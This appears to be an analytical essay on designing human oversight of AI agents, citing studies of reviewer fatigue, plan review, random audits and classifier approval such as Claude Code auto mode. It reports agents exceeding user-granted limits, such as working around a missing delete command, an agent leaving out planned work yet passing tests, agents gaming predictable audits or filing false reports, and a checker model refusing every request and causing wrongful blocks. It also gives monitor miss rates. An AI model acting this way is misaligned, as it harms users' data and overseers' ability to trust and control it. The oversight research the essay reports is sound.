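Emre Turan's model in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (June 2026) shows how more review could make a system less safe. A guard, which is software that scores actions for risk, allows the low-scoring ones and sends the rest to a person. This reviewer makes no mistakes until the number of reviews, *ℓ*, exceeds a capacity, *C*. After that, the chance of stopping a dangerous action is

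*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*)).

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 stops every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, 60% at the 45th review, and 20% from the 65th onwards. If the guard sends too few actions for review, it allows dangerous ones itself, and if it sends too many, the reviewer tires and approves dangerous ones.

| Capacity | Share sent at the safest setting | Dangerous actions that get through at that setting | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard sends everything |
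|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

These results are simulated. Turan applied the formula to 125 labelled actions by coding agents, most of them deliberately hard cases, and assumed the rate of decline instead of measuring it in people. The labels are also debatable, since three AI "personas" that labelled the same actions agreed only moderately (kappa 0.52). Turan therefore claims only that danger falls and then rises as the guard sends more actions to reviewers, not that real reviewers would produce these percentages.

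Even that pattern depends on the order of the queue, because an extra review can do harm in this model only if it comes before a dangerous action. Turan counts 83 of the 125 actions as dangerous. If the reviewer saw all 83 first, about 37% of them would get through by the formula even if every action were sent for review, which is less than the 42% in the table. No guard can sort that well, but a company with a rough risk score could put the riskiest items at the start of the shift before it removes any from the queue.

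Many people already ration their attention. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that 30.8% of surveyed software practitioners review an agent's changes step by step. Interviewees adjust how closely they review to the risk, task complexity, their trust in the agent and the available time. One described almost abandoning review under delivery pressure. Risk is a good reason to review one item instead of another, but a deadline isn't, so a company that wants fewer reviews should choose which ones to drop before it is under deadline pressure.

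### Reviewing plans and limits first

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes four kinds of oversight work among developers: setting limits before handing over a task, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result. Limits and plans can affect every item that follows. If the insurer's agents accept any storm within 50 kilometres of an address, a person who reads and corrects that rule once may prevent more wrong payments than someone who reads summaries all week.

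People can approve plans carelessly too, though. In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners, six of whom described skimming plans, limiting their time on them or passing them through. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they expected to inspect the result or could reverse it. One said that reading a section they had skipped would have saved 30 minutes during deployment.

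Felder and colleagues then built a tool that marks a plan's assumptions and lets developers comment on each part. Sixteen developers each planned one software feature with it and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. Review and revision took an average of 18.0 minutes with the tool and 8.2 without, including the time the agent spent on revisions. The developers corrected or added required behaviour 15 times with the tool and seven without, and asked for tests or other evidence 20 times with it and six without. They also felt more willing to let the agent proceed when using the tool, but did no better on a quiz about the plan and the code.

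The agents then carried out all 32 plans with no human help. They kept 42 of the 51 commitments that the developers had added (31 of 33 with the tool and 11 of 18 without it). Someone who approved the plans without looking at the results would have missed the nine broken commitments. The study can't show that closer review produced better software, because every version passed the researchers' tests of the requested features, including 16 that agents wrote without a plan. One version passed even though the agent had stopped after the server code and left out the planned web and mobile changes.

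A larger experiment found that human involvement can also make a good plan worse. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave 248 people an AI assistant for six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight, and let only some of them edit the assistant's plans. One plan combined two transactions in a single step, so the assistant missed one. Editing raised this plan's average quality from 2.0 to between 2.3 and 2.4 out of 5. But on the three tasks where the original plan scored 5, editing lowered the average to between 4.3 and 4.8.

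Involvement in planning also didn't make people better at judging whether to trust a plan. The assistant still produced a wrong result in 235 of the 717 tasks that had a perfect plan. Reviewing plans is therefore most useful where one plan governs many items and someone suspects that it is wrong. Reviewers still need to check what the agents did.

### Random audits

A random audit fully checks a small random sample of items, which lets the company estimate how many of the unchecked items are faulty. If the insurer's reviewer checks 30 random claims a day for 20 days and finds that 12 of the 600 are faulty, the estimated fault rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 3.5%. If the reviewer spent the same hours skimming 20,000 summaries, they would find only the faults visible in the summaries.

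Audits also find common errors quickly. A bad rule that spoils 5% of claims has a 79% chance of appearing in one day's sample of 30, and a 95% chance of appearing within two days. Rare errors take much longer. An error that affects one claim in 2,000 would take an average of 67 working days to appear.

An audit might also deter agents from misreporting, if a penalty follows. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) proposes that an AI auditor flag answers it thinks are wrong, and that a judge, who could be a person, also review a random share of the unflagged ones. If the judge finds an error the auditor missed, both the auditor and the agent that gave the answer can be penalised, so the auditor can't gain by staying silent. The checks need to be unpredictable, because an agent gaming the system could otherwise behave well only when it expects an audit. *Incentive-Responsive Agents*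 (2026) describes a scheduler that picks the most useful checks within a budget but randomises which claims they cover.

The penalty for a false report must be large if few false reports are caught. If an agent gains one point from every false report, the insurer audits 3% of claims, and its auditor recognises 60% of the false reports among them, the chance of catching a false report is 1.8%. The agent therefore gains on average from false reports unless the penalty exceeds about 56 points. The penalty must also affect something that influences the agent, such as its training or its permissions. It can't deter honest mistakes, such as, usually, reporting a storm in the wrong suburb.

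Most of the support for penalties is theoretical. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), for example, works out the best audits when an organisation has a fixed budget or pays per audit, and finds that under one of its assumptions adaptive audits have no advantage over non-adaptive ones. This result would make a simple lottery easier to defend, but it isn't evidence of how agents in a working collective would respond.

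The stronger objection to sampling is that it does nothing for the 970 customers a day whose claims nobody opened. The ICO's draft guidance supports this objection, since it treats an unchecked decision as one without meaningful human involvement, however good the sample. A statistician could reply that those customers are safer if audits halve the fault rate than if a person glances at every claim. Both can be right, because a lower fault rate helps customers as a group, but a customer with an unusual claim still needs someone to consider it.

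The insurer can serve both aims if it stops describing routine approvals as human decisions. It could tell customers that software settles routine claims, give a full review to anyone who asks, and audit a random sample of the rest. One hour a day is enough to audit five random claims, or 1,250 over 250 working days, and leaves the reviewer 30 minutes for each of the ten large claims. Reviews that customers request would need additional staff time. The sample should include refusals and low payments that customers accepted, because many people never complain.

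### Rotation and second reviewers

Rotation moves reviewers to a different queue before they get too used to one. The evidence for it is indirect. Felder and colleagues cite the GitHub study of repeat reviewers, which found that approvals rise and comments fall as people see more of agents' work. Rotation might help if habit is the cause, but if the reviewers have learned which agents to trust, it would lose that knowledge. A newcomer might not know, for example, that the weather agent confuses neighbouring suburbs.

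Keeping reviewers fresh may not be enough. In Turan's formula, five rested reviewers with 25 actions each would stop every dangerous action sent to them, but only because the formula assumes that rested reviewers are perfect. In the experiment that Anthropic commissioned, testers stopped only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. An insurer could test rotation cheaply by moving a random half of its reviewers to a new type of claim every two weeks and comparing the two groups' catch rates on seeded faults.

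A second reviewer, like a human check after the agents' own, adds value only by catching faults that earlier checks missed. If the first reviewer stops 60% of the faults in large claims and the second stops 30% of the remainder, together they stop 72%. The extra 12 percentage points might justify the second reviewer's wages on claims worth A$100,000 each, but not on claims for spoiled food.

Choosing the right second reviewer takes evidence that also costs money. *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) studies a team that can release either an analyst's original answer or the answer of one of several AI reviewers that have read it. To choose soundly, the team must buy independently verified answers, and sometimes the reviews as well. Bui and Mai calculate the fewest it needs, using records that include 2,000 exam questions and 48 forecast reports on Singapore's electricity demand. Their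 reviewers are AI models, but the same difficulty arises with people. An insurer with no checked claims to go by can only guess whether its most senior claims handler is the right second reviewer.

### Letting a classifier approve instead

The most radical proposal is to stop asking people to approve individual actions. Anthropic has largely done this with auto mode, in which a classifier judges Claude Code's actions. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan.

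OpenAI has made a similar change in Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate it with 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent may act freely. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user under manual approval. Instead, a separate agent reviewed them and denied seven. Codex found a safer route in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

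Anthropic argues that the classifier does better than the people it replaces. In the experiment, it stopped 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers stopped 13.6%. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 2.4% of those under auto mode and 6.3% of those under manual approval.

Users in the real sessions chose their own mode, so the figures don't come from a randomised trial. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, so cautious users may have picked manual approval for the work where serious harm was possible. The grading scale adds to this problem because it counts damage to a production system, or anything worse, as serious harm.

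The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. If each mode had 10,000 sessions, with 10% flagged in manual mode and 30% in auto mode, Anthropic's rates would imply serious unintended harm in 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions. Auto mode would then be slightly worse. Anthropic doesn't report the flagging rates, the number of sessions, or how often the AI model that graded the harm agreed with people. A trial could show which mode is safer by randomly assigning consenting users to a mode and counting serious harm in every session.

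Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering report, is more cautious. Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the classifier allowed 17% of them. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 30%. The sample came from actions that an employee had denied or that were flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that went unnoticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not agreed to let Claude overwrite its history. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action by hand.

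Independent researchers have focused on this question of consent. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks with deliberately ambiguous limits, such as cancelling "the stale jobs" when some of them belonged to other people. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that exceeded those limits, partly because the classifier never saw edits to files inside the project. When the usual command for deleting stored items was missing, the agent edited the list of items instead. The classifier allowed 70.3% of the excessive actions it did see.

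Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, repeated these tasks in November with newer versions of three products. The results depend heavily on what each test asks of the checker:

| Test | Actions that should have been stopped | Share allowed | Sound actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, tester experiment | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% | Not reported |
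| Anthropic, engineering report | 52 real actions beyond the user's wishes | 17% | 0.4% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Synthetic actions beyond the user's wishes | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Ji and colleagues, actions the classifier saw | 91 actions on ambiguous tasks | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Yang and colleagues, Claude Code | 24 actions on ambiguous tasks | 54% | 37% |
| Yang and colleagues, Codex | 84 actions on ambiguous tasks | 93% | 10% |
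| Yang and colleagues, Qwen Code | 35 actions on ambiguous tasks | 80% | 31% |

Ji and colleagues say their figures aren't comparable with the 17% because they built their tasks to sit on the edge of what the user had permitted. Ordinary work should contain far fewer such cases. The high miss rates in the two independent tests do show that an 89% catch rate on obviously dangerous commands is a poor guide to the catch rate on commands that are dangerous only because the files belong to someone else. Neither test included human reviewers, so we can't tell from them whether people would have done better.

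A stronger model didn't solve the problem. When Yang and colleagues sent the Claude Code requests to a more capable model, misses fell from 10 of 24 to one. But this model refused to answer every request that reached the second, more careful stage of checking, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134 on a separate set of 224 permitted actions.

The evidence favours classifiers over inattentive human approval of single commands, but it is much weaker when the approver is careful and knows the project. None of it concerns boundary review, where an error such as a payment for the wrong storm involves no dangerous command. Replacing approval prompts with classifiers may even add to the boundary reviewer's work. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, and someone still has to judge their quality.

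### What a person adds when the machine catches more

Some of what a checker needs to know can come only from a person. Of the 143 excessive actions in Yang and colleagues' tests, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating its limits, for example that the agent could delete only items in the development area that belonged to a user called Alex and to one named component. The checkers' miss rates on the same 132 actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and they also blocked fewer permitted actions. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no excessive actions in 384 runs.

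The researchers took those sentences from the answer key, so real users, who have to think of the limits themselves, would probably do less well. Still, the result suggests that a minute spent stating what the agents may touch can prevent more harm than many later approvals. It also shows that a person's authority here comes from knowing what is permitted, since even with better judgment, the checker wouldn't have known whose files the user was entitled to delete.

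People also have to decide which mistakes matter most. Turan's calculations treat letting through an action that should be blocked as 50 times as bad as a false alarm. At that ratio, before any allowance for fatigue, the best policy is to send almost everything to a person, and a lower ratio would favor a different policy. An insurer faces the same choice when it weighs delaying an honest customer's payment against paying a dishonest one. A classifier can apply any ratio it is given, but customers whose payments are delayed can reasonably expect a person to have chosen that ratio and to defend it.

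Someone must also be accountable for the result, because a classifier can't give a regulator an explanation that binds the company, or compensate a customer. This is a reason to name a responsible person, but not to make that person review 1,000 claims a day. The manager who sets the agents' limits, reads the audit results and can change the system is a better choice than a reviewer who has 21.6 seconds per claim.

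That manager also needs the power to stop everything. Auto mode checks one action at a time and hands control back to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is present, Claude Code ends the process. Neither rule would detect that 300 separate payments rely on the same wrong storm. An auditor who finds three of them in a sample of 30 can protect three customers by refusing those claims, or all 300 by pausing every payment linked to that storm.

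The pause has to work, and a button on a screen is poor evidence that it does. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends tracing a proposed action from its approval to the lasting change it makes, to check whether the person's decision could have changed anything. The author's own approval queue failed this audit. An insurer could run the same check by ordering a halt during normal operations and counting the payments that still go out.
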